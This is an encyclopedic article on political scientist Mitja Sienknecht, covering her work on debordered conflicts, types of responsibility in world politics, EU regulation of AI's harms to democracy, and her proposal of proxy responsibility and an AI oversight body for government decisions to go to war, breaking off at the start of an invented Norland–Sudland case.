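# Mitja Sienknecht, scholar of conflict, responsibility and AI in decisions to go to war

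## Career and the path to studying AI and war

Mitja Sienknecht is a German scholar of international relations who works on armed conflict, responsibility in world politics and, since 2023, the use of artificial intelligence in decisions to go to war. Her early research asked how a conflict inside one state comes to involve governments and organisations far beyond it. Her later work starts from the problem that, if software helps a government decide whether to go to war and the decision turns out to be wrong, it may be impossible to hold either the software or any one official responsible. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, she proposes that people take on responsibility for such decisions by proxy, and that governments add an AI oversight body to their decision process to make this possible.

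### Education and academic posts

Sienknecht studied political science at Bielefeld University from 2002 to 2006 and then international politics and peace research at the University of Tübingen, where she received her master's degree in 2009. She spent a term of her master's in the peace and conflict research department at Uppsala University in Sweden. According to the European New School of Digital Studies' *CV Dr. Mitja Sienknecht* (January 2022), she also worked for some months in 2008 and 2009 at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, on European foreign policy and the EU's relations with Turkey.

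She continued to study Turkey for her doctorate. In 2009 she joined a research training group on global governance at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), and in 2015 she completed a thesis on how the Kurdish conflict spread beyond Turkey's borders. Jürgen Neyer, a political scientist at Viadrina, and Mathias Albert of Bielefeld supervised her. She interviewed EU staff and non-governmental organisations in Strasbourg and Brussels. In 2012, as a visiting scholar at Koç University in Istanbul, she travelled to Diyarbakır, a mainly Kurdish city, to talk to local politicians and civil society groups.

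Several of her research jobs overlapped with the thesis. From late 2012 to late 2014 she worked at Albert's chair in Bielefeld on a study of the UN's assistance mission in Iraq, for which she interviewed UN personnel in New York. From 2013 to 2015 she also worked at Neyer's chair at Viadrina, where she studied how European institutions make decisions on asylum and on foreign and security policy. After two shorter research posts at Viadrina's centre for border studies, she joined Michael Zürn's global governance department at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center in June 2017. In January 2020 she moved to the University of Münster to work at the chair of Antje Vetterlein, with whom she later published on responsibility.

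She returned to Viadrina in October 2021 for a one-year post as interim professor of European and international politics. That December she also became a postdoctoral researcher at the university's European New School of Digital Studies, whose founding director was Neyer.

It is less clear where she works now. Her last post on public record is the postdoctoral one at European University Viadrina, and her CV of July 2024 gives its end date as November 2025. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 27 January 2026) still gives her affiliation as the European New School, and Viadrina's faculty page, *Dr. Mitja Sienknecht*, still listed her as project staff in June 2026. Neither is conclusive, because journals often print the affiliation an author had when submitting and university pages go out of date.

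### The SKILL project

The post was part of SKILL, whose German name means "social science AI laboratory for research-based learning". The European New School ran it with Viadrina's centre for teaching and learning and two computing groups at the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, and Neyer led the consortium. European University Viadrina's factsheet, *Sozialwissenschaftliches KI-Labor für Forschendes Lernen (SKILL)*, lists a budget of about €2 million for 2022 to 2025, from the federal research ministry and the states of Brandenburg and Thuringia. Slightly more than half went to Viadrina.

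SKILL set out to build a search engine that would find the claims and reasons inside texts, not just texts on a topic. The project's page, European New School of Digital Studies' *SKILL*, describes software that would recognise, analyse and visualise the structure of arguments in scholarly articles and political debates. Such software learns from examples marked up by hand, so in its first year the project wrote a scheme for marking up arguments, trained ten students to apply it and began assembling what it called the largest annotated body of texts on international politics. It also negotiated with academic publishers, including Oxford University Press and Sage, for permission to process their literature databases by machine.

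The neural network was programmed after that. *Forschendes Lernen mit KI im Sozialwissenschaftlichen KI-Labor für Forschendes Lernen (SKILL)* (Girgensohn, Mundorf and colleagues, 2023), a concept paper Sienknecht wrote with twelve others, described the tool as still in development in November 2023. A 2025 article by the team is about how taking part in training an AI system helps students think critically.

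Sienknecht coordinated the political science unit of the SKILL project with Neyer and Sassan Gholiagha, according to her European New School of Digital Studies profile, *Dr. Mitja Sienknecht*. Although SKILL was unrelated to weapons or defence, it put her in daily contact with people who build AI systems and with the question of what students should and should not leave to such systems.

Her interest in technology and war predates her work with Erskine. Her CV of January 2022 lists the "digitalization of violence" as a subject of her research at the European New School, about a year and a half before the first workshop in Canberra. She also wrote on civilian AI. A 2024 article with Jelena Cupać, summarised on the page of Neyer's chair (European University Viadrina's *Professur für Europäische und Internationale Politik*), examines how the EU tries to protect democracy from harmful uses of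 AI. Cupać and Sienknecht distinguish harm to people's rights from harm to the democratic system as a whole. They find four main instruments in the EU's documents (prohibition, transparency, risk management and digital education) and conclude that these protect people's rights fairly well but leave ample room for harm to the democratic system. Her work on war is also concerned with harm that cannot be understood in terms of a single victim or culprit.

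### AI and the resort to force

Most debate about military AI concerns weapons and targeting in the conduct of war, such as drones that select their own targets or the software that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend whom or what to strike. The project that Sienknecht joined in 2023 is instead about the resort to force, meaning a state's decision whether and when to start a war or a military intervention. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe this change of subject as a move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

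Ethics and law both treat the decision to go to war separately from the conduct of war. In the just war tradition, the body of moral thought on when and how war is permissible, *jus ad bellum* covers the decision to fight and *jus in bello* covers the fighting itself. In law, international humanitarian law governs how armies behave during a war, while the decision to begin one falls under the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force with explicit exceptions, such as self-defence. A war can therefore be unlawful even if every soldier obeys the rules of combat, and an AI system could contribute to such a war by giving a government bad advice about an enemy's intentions, even if the system controls no weapons.

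Erskine and Miller see two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. One is through decision-support systems, which offer predictions or recommendations to the leaders who make the final decision. Such a system might estimate how likely a neighbour is to attack within the month, or what a blockade would lead to, and may take over the work of some analysts and advisers. The other is through automated self-defence, in which a system can start an armed response without a human decision at that moment. Erskine and Miller's examples are automated replies to cyber attacks, and encounters between two states' uncrewed submarines or aircraft that escalate although neither government wanted a fight. A 2024 conference panel of the British International Studies Association (BISA) added responses to nuclear threats.

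Decision support and automated self-defence raise different problems of responsibility. With decision support, a person always gives the order, and the difficulty is judging how far to blame someone who relied on a forecast that nobody in the room could check. With automated self-defence, the last human choice was made earlier, perhaps by years, by the people who built the system, set its rules and switched it on. Sienknecht's articles address both, although an oversight body that advises officials while they deliberate is better suited to decision support.

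### The Erskine–Miller project

Toni Erskine is professor of international politics at the Australian National University and directed its Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs from 2018 to 2023, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Professor Toni Erskine*. From 2022 to 2025 she led the project *Anticipating the Future of War*, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. Steven Miller of Harvard's Belfer Center convened its workshops with her and edited its publications. The project's report of recommendations to the department, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, appeared in August 2025. In it, Erskine sets out four "complications" that she and Miller expect AI to bring to decisions on war.

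The first is the displacement of human judgement, which may affect deterrence and unintended escalation. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who wrote one of the report's policy briefs, notes that errors could arise if a government trains a system badly, another state poisons its data, or two states' systems interact in ways that neither foresaw. Deeks thinks a state that resorted to force because of such an error would probably break international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or it had another recognised excuse. The group also sees possible benefits in AI. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that in a nuclear crisis it could help leaders to see that an opponent is acting out of fear. Their hypothesis rests on theory and on thought experiments about past crises, including the Cuban missile crisis.

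The second concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces without question. Officials who defer to a system use their own expertise less and may lose it over time. Erskine and Miller think that language models make this worse, because fluent text looks like the product of careful thought. They also deny that such models deliberate, understand or seek the truth at all. That position is contested, but the concern about deference doesn't depend on it. Leaders have more reason to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, which leaves them less prepared when it is wrong.

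The third complication is opacity. If neither ministers nor their advisers can reconstruct how a system reached its warning, they will struggle to justify a war to their own parliament or to other states, and the decision may lose legitimacy at home and abroad. The fourth is AI's effect on organisations, on which the project's documents differ. The report to the Australian government says that AI may either degrade or enhance decision-making and chains of command. Erskine's submission to the UN Secretary-General, an abridged version under the same title, describes only harm, saying that AI would aggravate the existing pathologies of organisations and might disrupt their chains of command. The Australian wording is easier to defend, since no government has yet published a record of how such a system affected its deliberations.

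In Sienknecht's account of the responsibility gap, nobody can properly attribute an AI-influenced decision to one individual, partly because the system is opaque and partly because so many people contribute to the outcome.

Both versions of the report name Sienknecht as one of 22 contributing researchers, whose fields include law, philosophy, computer science, psychology and mathematics. They developed their findings at two workshops at the Australian National University in Canberra, in June 2023 and July 2024. The project also held a one-day roundtable around the time of the second workshop, where nine senior Australian officials, most of them from the defence and foreign ministries, discussed the draft recommendations. The researchers remained responsible for the text. The report advises the Australian government, which paid for it, but is not a statement of Australian policy.

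For the project's first special issue, in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024, Sienknecht wrote an article on proxy responsibility and, with Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller, another on the education of AI developers. The second collection, published in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* in 2025 and 2026, includes her article on the oversight body and another, written with Müller and Chiodo, on the people who fit AI systems into existing institutions. She presented her argument on proxy responsibility at BISA's conferences, first in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) and a year later in *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), where the proposed institution was still called the "AI department".

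She also commented on Erskine and Miller's introduction, and Erskine thanks her, Tuukka Kaikkonen and Emily Hitchman for help with the policy report. Sienknecht and Erskine have worked together through the group, and Viadrina's list of Sienknecht's recent publications has no article by the two of them alone.

### How near such use is

All of this work assumes that governments will use AI in these decisions. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for existing AI systems "imminent and inevitable". They point out that courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on AI to support or replace human decisions, and that governments would want it for tasks such as spotting threats and predicting an adversary's next move. They add that no state wants to fall behind its rivals.

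Erskine and Miller's last reason is commercial. They conclude that advice on war from algorithms has become part of the AI industry's business model. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Meta opened its Llama models to similar customers that month, and Scale AI built a version of Llama for planning operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. OpenAI made an agreement with the weapons maker Anduril in December, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

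The comparison with courts and hospitals is the weakest of these reasons, because those institutions produce thousands of similar cases on which developers can train and check a system. Decisions to go to war are rare and unlike one another, and no one can know how a war would have gone if the government decided against it. The commercial evidence is stronger because the contracts exist, but a company's promise about "decision-making" in an announcement is little evidence of who reads the output, or at what level of government.

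There is little evidence of how AI has actually been used in decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the security consultancy Rhombus Power has tested systems to anticipate an adversary's military aggression, and that Silicon Valley contractors working with American special forces built a tool to predict Taliban attacks. They also note that AI already influences decisions on war indirectly, since intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse the information that leaders receive. This indirect use is the best-supported part of their case, and none of their examples shows a government that went to war, or held back, on a machine's recommendation. Erskine and Miller grant that their proposal "remains speculative", though they say it is based on present technology and on changes in other fields. In June 2026, the description of a roundtable on the project's final stage,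 BISA's *Computer Says “War”?* (2026), still referred to "impending changes" visible in nascent form.

Nuclear weapons cast doubt on the claim that military uses of AI are inevitable. Full automation could in principle strengthen deterrence, because a machine would retaliate faster and more reliably than a frightened leader. Governments have still rejected it. The United States has promised since 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that such decisions should stay under human control. So states can refuse a military use of AI when they fear it enough. However, the pledges don't cover software that informs these decisions, so a president with sole authority to order a launch may still be looking at an assessment that software produced.

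### The gap in international rules

Outside the nuclear field, Erskine and Miller find almost no rules on AI in the resort to force. The UN's group of governmental experts works on lethal autonomous weapons, which were also the subject of a 2023 General Assembly resolution. The United States drafted and promoted a political declaration that came out of a February 2023 summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, and 51 countries had signed it by that November. The declaration treats military AI as a matter of weapons systems and calls for states to respect international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

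Erskine and Miller offer several explanations. Regulators focus on the direct harm weapons do, and a program that summarises threats for a cabinet seems harmless by comparison. The same program may also have ordinary civilian uses. Governments deliberate on war in secret and guard their freedom to do so, so they are unlikely to invite outside limits on how they decide. Diplomats are also hard to interest in a danger that has not yet materialised. The secrecy is a problem for any remedy, including Sienknecht's, because outsiders can inspect a weapon or count launchers but have little means of verifying what software a national security council consulted.

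In September 2024, a second summit, held in Seoul, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold of conflict among the risks of military AI, and refers to the UN Charter as well as to humanitarian law. In December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, asking the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Erskine responded with a submission that named Sienknecht among the researchers, and the Secretary-General's report on the views received followed in June 2025. The Seoul blueprint is not binding, and the request for views does not limit what a state may consult before it goes to war.

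## Research on conflict, borders and responsibility before the work on war and AI

Springer VS published Sienknecht's doctoral thesis in German as *Entgrenzte Konflikte in der Weltgesellschaft* ("Debordered conflicts in world society"; Sienknecht, 2017). A conflict inside one state becomes debordered when it comes to involve actors and institutions beyond that state, such as the United Nations or the European Union.

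### Conflict as communication

The term "world society" comes from sociology. In everyday speech, a society is the population of a country, as in "Turkish society". Holzer, in *Stell die Verbindung her!*, describes a long debate over whether sociologists should use the word this way, a practice critics call methodological nationalism. Niklas Luhmann, the German sociologist whose systems theory Sienknecht uses, rejected it. He held that a society consists of communication, and that there is now only one society, divided into states, because a message can reach almost anyone on earth. On this view, a mayor in Diyarbakır and an official in Brussels already belong to the same society, and the researcher has to explain how a dispute in one place comes to be discussed in the other.

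Sienknecht treats conflict as communication too. Her article *Entgrenzte Konfliktkommunikation* (Sienknecht, 2018) won the journal *Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen*'s best paper award for a 2017 conference in Bremen. In her account, a conflict arises when one side rejects what the other expects of it. For example, a government might expect a minority to use only the official language in schools. The minority refuses, the government punishes the refusal, and soon each side expects hostility from the other and acts accordingly. The conflict then tends to absorb new issues. At the extreme, it becomes a violent struggle for power that the original issue no longer explains.

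A conflict also absorbs people and resources. In a conference abstract that the young researchers' network jungeafk published in *AFK-EUPRA* (2017), Sienknecht calls conflicts "parasitic" social systems. Luhmann's term means that a conflict lives off existing relationships and draws their attention and energy into itself.

When a state shuts a minority out of politics, the group cannot press its demands through the usual channels at home, so it turns to an international organisation. It either appeals to norms the organisation professes or seeks a formal relationship with it. Governments have embassies and delegations for this purpose, but a rebel group has to build its own channels. If the organisation responds, the group comes to expect further responses and the organisation further appeals. Sienknecht argues that these expectations make the organisation part of the conflict, whereas peace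 research often treats it as an outside mediator or observer.

She distinguishes territorial, symbolic and functional dimensions of debordering. These correspond to the boundaries of a nation-state's territory, national identity and political system, which the state normally keeps aligned. A conflict can cross one of these boundaries without crossing the others. For instance, a group may fight only on home soil and still take its case to a parliament abroad.

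### The Kurdish conflict

The main case in both the thesis and the article is the conflict between the Turkish government and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began its armed campaign in 1984. The book's seventh chapter, *Entgrenzung des Konfliktsystems (1984–2013)* (Sienknecht, 2018), covers the debordering of the conflict.

Part of this process was military. The PKK's leaders took refuge in neighbouring countries and trained fighters in Syria and northern Iraq. Turkey bombed PKK camps in Iraq, and in 1998 it threatened Syria with war for sheltering the party's leader, Abdullah Öcalan. Sienknecht concentrates on the political side, especially how the EU became part of the conflict. She conducted interviews in Diyarbakır, in Turkey's mainly Kurdish southeast, and in Brussels and Strasbourg, where the EU has its main institutions.

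The EU is a favourable case for her theory. Turkey has been a candidate for membership since 1999, which gave the EU a reason to comment on the treatment of Kurds and Kurdish groups a reason to lobby in Brussels. A rebel movement in a country that seeks nothing from the EU has less leverage. The Kurdish case can therefore show how debordering happens, but not reliably how often.

Sienknecht later found that rebels had used debordering strategies in 63% of the conflicts that ended between 1989 and 2006. International organisations responded to them in 65% of those cases, or about four in ten of all the conflicts. The 65% response rate does not by itself show that the strategies worked. Larger and better organised rebel groups may be more likely to open offices abroad and also more likely to attract attention for other reasons, such as the scale of the fighting.

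The claim that international organisations belong to the conflict is harder to test. It matters in practice because an organisation that answers rebels can change what they do next, even if it considers itself neutral. But if a reply is enough to make an organisation part of a conflict, the UN is part of nearly all conflicts, and the theory does little to explain how much difference it makes in each. An organisation can also be part of a conflict without sympathising with the rebels. The EU, for example, put the PKK on its list of terrorist organisations in 2002.

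### Iraq and the borders of Europe

According to the CV published by the European New School of Digital Studies, the Bielefeld project on the UN mission in Iraq examined how the UN's decisions on Iraq moved between two ways of describing the situation, peacebuilding and "securitization", in which officials present an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. In 2017, Sienknecht and her Bielefeld colleague Kerstin Eppert published a chapter on the reverse process, in which an issue stops being treated as a threat. The chapter traced this process between the Security Council and UN missions.

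At Viadrina she worked on Europe's borders and on why the EU expresses concern for refugees but often keeps them out. In *Contesting the European Asylum and Border Regime*, Neyer, Sienknecht and Martin (2015) suggest that scholars disagree about EU asylum policy because they treat the EU as a single actor. In their view, cosmopolitan arguments, which hold that people have claims on us whatever their citizenship, count at some levels of EU decision-making, while protectionist arguments dominate at others.

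Neyer and colleagues attribute the difference to accountability. Every institution reflects the preferences of its decision-makers, but some also have to answer to arguments from the wider public. This is more likely when an institution is open, the public can examine what it does, and it is clear who is politically responsible. In the abstract of their conference paper, they set out this argument and promise evidence for it. The argument would fail if an open institution with a clear line of responsibility proved just as protectionist as a closed one, which is quite possible when voters want fewer refugees.

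Sienknecht then began to study responsibility in its own right. She spoke on the EU's responsibility for refugees in Frankfurt in 2016 and on "cosmopolitan responsibility" in Oslo in 2017, in a talk whose title contrasted normative aspirations with political reality. For a workshop in Münster, she wrote about how the UN and regional organisations construct and contest responsibility between them. A later chapter dealt with conflicts in which several responsibility relations overlap. This topic connects her early research on conflict and borders with her work on responsibility, since a debordered conflict involves more organisations that might be expected to act.

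### Who is responsible to whom

*Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* (Sienknecht and Vetterlein, 2023) is the fullest statement of this research. It starts from the complaint that governments facing a global problem tend to ask who caused it, and that nobody has to act when they cannot identify a culprit. Sienknecht and Vetterlein think there are other good grounds for assigning responsibility and that political debate should use them.

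Sienknecht and Vetterlein describe responsibility as a triangle. One actor is responsible to another for the consequences of what it did or failed to do, on the basis of a standard set by an authority. In a criminal trial, the accused is responsible to the victim for the harm, and the law is the authority under which the accused may have to justify their actions and face a penalty. The responsible actor can also be an organisation. Sienknecht and Vetterlein draw here on Erskine and others, who count an organisation as a moral agent if it has an identity beyond that of its members, a structure for making decisions, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit.

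In world politics, parts of the triangle are often missing. There may be no rule, or nobody may be able to say which of many actors did the harm. Governments, companies and campaigners then "construct" responsibility by stating what they expect of one another and defending those expectations on ethical grounds.

The cases then fall into four types of responsibility, depending on whether there is a fixed set of rules and whether the link between the responsible actor and those affected is direct or diffuse. Each type has a typical problem and a principle that may help with it.

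| Type | Rules | Link | Typical problem | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Fixed | Direct | Actors break the rules and escape punishment | Whoever caused the harm (contribution principle) |
| Prescribed | Fixed | Diffuse | Actors dispute whose job it is | Whoever is able to help (capacity principle) |
| Structural | Missing or unclear | Direct | No rule covers the harm | Whoever gained from the injustice (beneficiary principle) |
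| Discursive | Missing or unclear | Diffuse | The harm is new and poorly understood | Whoever has a connection to the harm (connectedness principle) |

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is their example of obligatory responsibility. The rule and the culprit are clear, but the rule is hard to enforce against a powerful state. NATO's intervention in Kosovo illustrates the prescribed type. The Security Council had the formal responsibility but was deadlocked, so NATO claimed the task. EU dairy subsidies are their example of structural responsibility, because the subsidies let European producers undercut African ones without breaking any rule. Their example of connectedness is a shopper who buys a smartphone made in unsafe conditions. The shopper didn't create the conditions but is linked to them through the purchase.

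The beneficiary principle requires a baseline, and Sienknecht and Vetterlein cite three candidates from the philosopher Christian Barry: how well off the actor was before the injustice, how well off it would be now without it, or how well off it would be in a fully just world. What a former colonial power owes could differ greatly depending on the baseline. The capacity principle is simpler, but the political theorist David Karp rejects it for companies' human rights duties. He would assign such duties only to actors that are public in a relevant sense, which includes only some companies. Sienknecht and Vetterlein accept that this may hold for human rights but still think capacity is a suitable test for climate policy or poverty.

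### Testing the scheme on climate change

They apply the typology to climate change and find all four types. In April 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found the country's climate law partly unconstitutional because it planned emission cuts only up to 2030 and left the rest of the burden to younger people. This is an example of obligatory responsibility, because a court held a government to a rule. Disputes over how much each country should cut belong to the prescribed type. The profits of fossil fuel companies are a matter of structural responsibility, and job losses in the move to a green economy are a matter of discursive responsibility.

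The exercise shows that asking "who caused it?" is too narrow. Under climate agreements, richer countries are already expected to do more, whatever their exact share of the damage. The exercise also exposes a weakness, because the type depends heavily on how one describes the problem. Fossil fuel companies' link to emissions is direct if one looks at who extracted the fuel, and diffuse if one counts everyone who burned it. Sienknecht and Vetterlein themselves note that responsibility relations vary with which emissions a calculation includes.

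The principles don't correspond neatly to the types either. The article uses the rule of "common but differentiated" responsibility, by which countries share the task unequally, as an example of both the capacity principle and the beneficiary principle. In practice the two can conflict. A country that grew rich from coal and has since become poor owes a great deal under the beneficiary principle but little under the capacity principle, and the typology doesn't rank them. Sienknecht and Vetterlein accept that several principles may apply at once and that having more of them could encourage actors to shift responsibility to others. They reply that avoiding the debate would not solve the problem. That is fair, but the scheme is still more useful for widening a negotiation than for ending it.

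Some of this reappears in the later work on war. The article appeared in April 2023, two months before the first workshop in Canberra, and already covers the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. It also presents AI as a case of discursive responsibility and discusses whether software developers, the organisations that deploy a system, its users or all of them should answer for what it does. However, it uses "responsibility gap" more broadly than is usual in the debate on AI, counting Russia's impunity as a gap even though it is clear who is responsible.

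### The EU, AI and democracy

Sienknecht turned to the rules for AI in *Regulate against the machine* (Cupać and Sienknecht, 2024), which examines the instruments the EU plans to use against AI's harm to democracy and what is wrong with them. Cupać and Sienknecht chose the EU because it had gone furthest in regulating AI. The harms they discuss include profiling and targeting of voters, and disinformation spread by social bots and troll farms.

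Their standard is deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions gain legitimacy from open argument among citizens. They use a systemic version, which assesses the whole network of places where people argue, from parliaments to social media, instead of one forum at a time. This lets them distinguish rights-based harm from systemic harm. For example, a targeted political advertisement may violate nobody's rights if it is clearly labelled and uses data the voter agreed to share. But if millions of voters each receive a different message, they may no longer be arguing about the same claims, and no individual's complaint would cover that harm.

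Cupać and Sienknecht examined binding and non-binding EU documents, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the rules on political advertising. They concluded that the EU's instruments protect individual rights better than they protect the democratic system. A study of documents can establish what the EU intends to do, but not how much harm the rules prevent, because that depends on enforcement.

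Later critics have reached similar conclusions. Youngs (2025), in *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, argues that the EU's pursuit of technological sovereignty has often pushed democracy aside, and calls for more citizen engagement and accountability. CETEP (2026), in a policy brief on democracy and AI, finds that EU rules still do not deal adequately with changes to the information environment. It recommends widening the definitions of "systemic risk" and "manipulation" in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act to cover the harm synthetic content does to that environment. The Digital Services Act already recognises systemic harm by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks to public debate and elections. The dispute is over whether the definitions in EU law are broad enough and whether regulators have the resources and the access to platforms' data to enforce the rules.

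## Proxy responsibility and the proposed AI oversight body

Sienknecht argues for proxy responsibility and the AI oversight body in two articles, from 2024 and 2025. In both, she asks who should be held responsible when a government starts a war based on AI recommendations.

### The steps of the argument

Sienknecht starts from the premise that AI systems are not moral agents, meaning beings that can weigh reasons, act on them and answer for the result. On this view, blaming an AI system for a war makes no more sense than blaming a faulty radar. People who think future systems might qualify can still accept this for now, since no court or parliament can punish a program or make it justify itself.

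She then turns to the problem of many hands. Engineers train the system, officials buy it, analysts supply it with intelligence, an adviser summarises its output and a cabinet acts on the summary, so each contributor can blame the others. Large organisations had this problem long before computers, but an inquiry could often find the bad decision by reading the files. That is harder when the system is opaque. In the project's policy report, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis note that nobody can audit certain points on the path to a decision once machine learning is involved. Sienknecht calls the result a "socio-technical responsibility gap", a term that locates the gap in the combination of people and machine.

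The argument also needs a moral premise. In her abstract for BISA's 2024 conference, Sienknecht calls it ethically unacceptable that lethal violence could occur with no responsible subject to blame for wrongdoing. The premise has to be that people choose war, and that a government which chooses it owes the victims somebody who will answer for it. It can't be that every death needs a culprit, since people die in earthquakes without anyone being responsible. Leaders who expect no blame also have less reason to be careful.

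This premise could support either proxy responsibility or the conclusion that governments should not use the machine at all. Sienknecht draws the second conclusion for fully autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, and her brief for the policy report recommends an international ban on them. Where AI contributes to a decision on war, she concludes that designated people must take on the responsibility that the machine cannot bear, which she calls "second-order" or indirect responsibility.

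### Disputes over the gap

Much of the debate on responsibility gaps concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Oimann (2022), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, describes a surge of philosophical work on whether the autonomy of such weapons creates a gap and how to close it. In a well-known example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a commander switches on an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. Blaming the commander seems unfair because the commander neither chose the victim nor could foresee the choice.

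*The Start Button Problem* (2025) directly challenges this reasoning. It argues that a machine is not an agent, so the commander still has control over it, though that control may be less direct than before. Whoever starts the machine performs the last act of will that leads to the death, which would not have happened otherwise. But performing the last voluntary act is not enough to make someone blameworthy. If someone presses the button in a lift and it falls, nobody blames them if they had no reason to suspect a fault. The argument is stronger for decision support, because the leader reads the machine's output and then gives a separate order.

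The formal test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives the same answer. Under this test, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, they had a strategy that would have prevented it. A procedure is "gap-free" if every possible ending has at least one responsible person. In the paper's example, a nuclear launch requires the President to authorise it and then officers to turn their keys. The President is responsible if the launch goes ahead, having had the option to decline. The procedure has gaps only at the two endings without a launch, because nobody could have brought the launch about alone.

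By this test, a president who orders a war on a machine's advice is always responsible for it, but a cabinet may not be. If five ministers vote at the same moment under majority rule and all favour war, none of them could have stopped it alone. Nobody is then responsible under the test, whether or not a machine advised them. This supports the view that the responsibility gap is only the old problem of many hands in a new setting.

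Other critics hold that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little, because many people are responsible at once for the harm an AI system causes. This view is known as responsibility abundance. A related position is that autonomous machines create a gap in control. On this view, a leader who hands a decision to a system that nobody can control deserves blame for doing so, whatever the system does next.

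These objections weaken the claim that there is a responsibility gap more than they weaken Sienknecht's proposal. Even if a prime minister is fully to blame for ordering a war, someone should have known that the forecast behind it was unreliable. And if ten people share the blame, a government still has to decide beforehand which of them checks the training data. Proxy responsibility is more convincing as a way to assign such duties in advance than as a way to find someone to blame when nobody otherwise would be.

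### Answering for something one did not decide

A proxy is ordinarily someone, such as a lawyer or an ambassador, who acts for a person who authorised them. In Sienknecht's account, the software produces the output and the human stands in for it only by taking responsibility, more like a parent who pays for a window that a small child has broken. Sienknecht and Vetterlein had already argued that causing harm is only one of several good grounds for responsibility. Proxy responsibility extends that argument to people who answer for a machine because of the position they hold.

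In 2024 Sienknecht added that a more autonomous machine needs a denser web of proxy responsibility relations around it. She places the AI within wider political, military and economic systems and looks for layers of responsibility among the people there. A few relations may be enough for a forecast that a minister reads before deciding. Someone vouches for the system, someone else presents its output, and the minister decides. In automated self-defence no minister decides at the moment of response, so other people have to answer for the threshold that triggers it, the tests the system passed and the decision to switch it on.

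The rule is sensible, but it can make the original problem worse, because a denser web involves more people and the number of people involved helped create the responsibility gap. Making many people vaguely responsible for a system is hardly better than making no one responsible. The web helps only if each relation makes a particular person responsible for a particular task, and that person knows this before anything goes wrong. Sienknecht's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons suggests that she also thinks no web is dense enough beyond some level of autonomy.

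Proxy responsibility also has to be fair to the proxies. People normally deserve blame only for what they could have known and changed. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, describes a system that narrows the options to one suitable and one unsuitable action. The overseer formally has a choice, but it would be unreasonable to hold them morally responsible for it. Erskine and Miller warn of a similar problem in government, where leaders who are formally in charge of a nuclear decision may end up merely endorsing AI outputs that they can neither understand nor effectively audit.

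Separating duty from blame removes part of the difficulty. A person can accept the duty to check a system, explain its limits and account to parliament for its failures, and deserve blame only for doing this badly. Ministers sometimes resign over a departmental mistake that nobody thinks they made themselves, which is fair if they took the job freely and knew what came with it. It would be unfair to punish a proxy for an error that no amount of care would have revealed. But if proxy responsibility is only a duty of this kind, there will still be wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame, which is the situation Sienknecht set out to rule out.

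### What the body would do

In her 2025 article, Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body, which she argues would create the preconditions for attributing proxy responsibility to individuals. Individuals would still bear the responsibility, and the body would make it reasonable to expect them to.

In her brief for the policy report, Sienknecht places the body where the political, military, legal and economic systems meet. Its members would be experts in law, ethics, technology and civil society, along with developers, decision-makers and the integrators who fit AI systems into existing institutions. She wants the military to integrate the body "horizontally", which suggests a department alongside others instead of another level in the chain of command. It would have strong links to the political, legal and economic systems and would advise the groups involved in deciding whether to resort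 to force. She also describes it as a source of ethical guidance and a mechanism for democratic oversight.

Sienknecht gives the oversight body only an advisory role. This has a clear advantage in a democracy, because the decision to go to war stays with people whom voters can remove. A veto would hand part of the decision to unelected specialists and give leaders someone else to blame. Davis would give experts a larger role, with senior officers and intelligence specialists who have basic technical training serving as core decision-makers. However, leaders can ignore a purely advisory body, and they are most likely to do so when they already want the war.

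Advice can still affect responsibility, because it changes what people know. A minister who has heard that a forecast is weak in a particular situation can no longer plead ignorance, nor can an engineer whose job was to report the weakness say that nobody asked. But the body can't make an opaque system transparent. Its specialists may know how often a system has been right without knowing why it now predicts an attack.

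The body's membership is a weak point because developers might have to judge systems they built, and decision-makers would in part be advising themselves. In another of the report's briefs, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams of the Australian National University suggest an independent regulator to make sure that experts assess the risks properly, and recommend looking at how governments control other hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power. A regulator outside the military would be freer to criticise it but might see less of what goes on inside. Sienknecht's body would have better access, but to provide democratic oversight it would also need to report to someone outside the armed forces, such as a parliamentary committee, and her brief includes no such duty.

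### An invented case

Suppose a country, Norland, sees its neighbour, Sudland, moving missile launchers towards the border. Norland's decision-support system puts the chance of an attack within three days at 87% and ranks a pre-emptive strike above every other option. The prime minister orders the strike, and it kills 300 people. Sudland had only been holding an exercise. The system's training data included many military build-ups that led to war and hardly any that did not.

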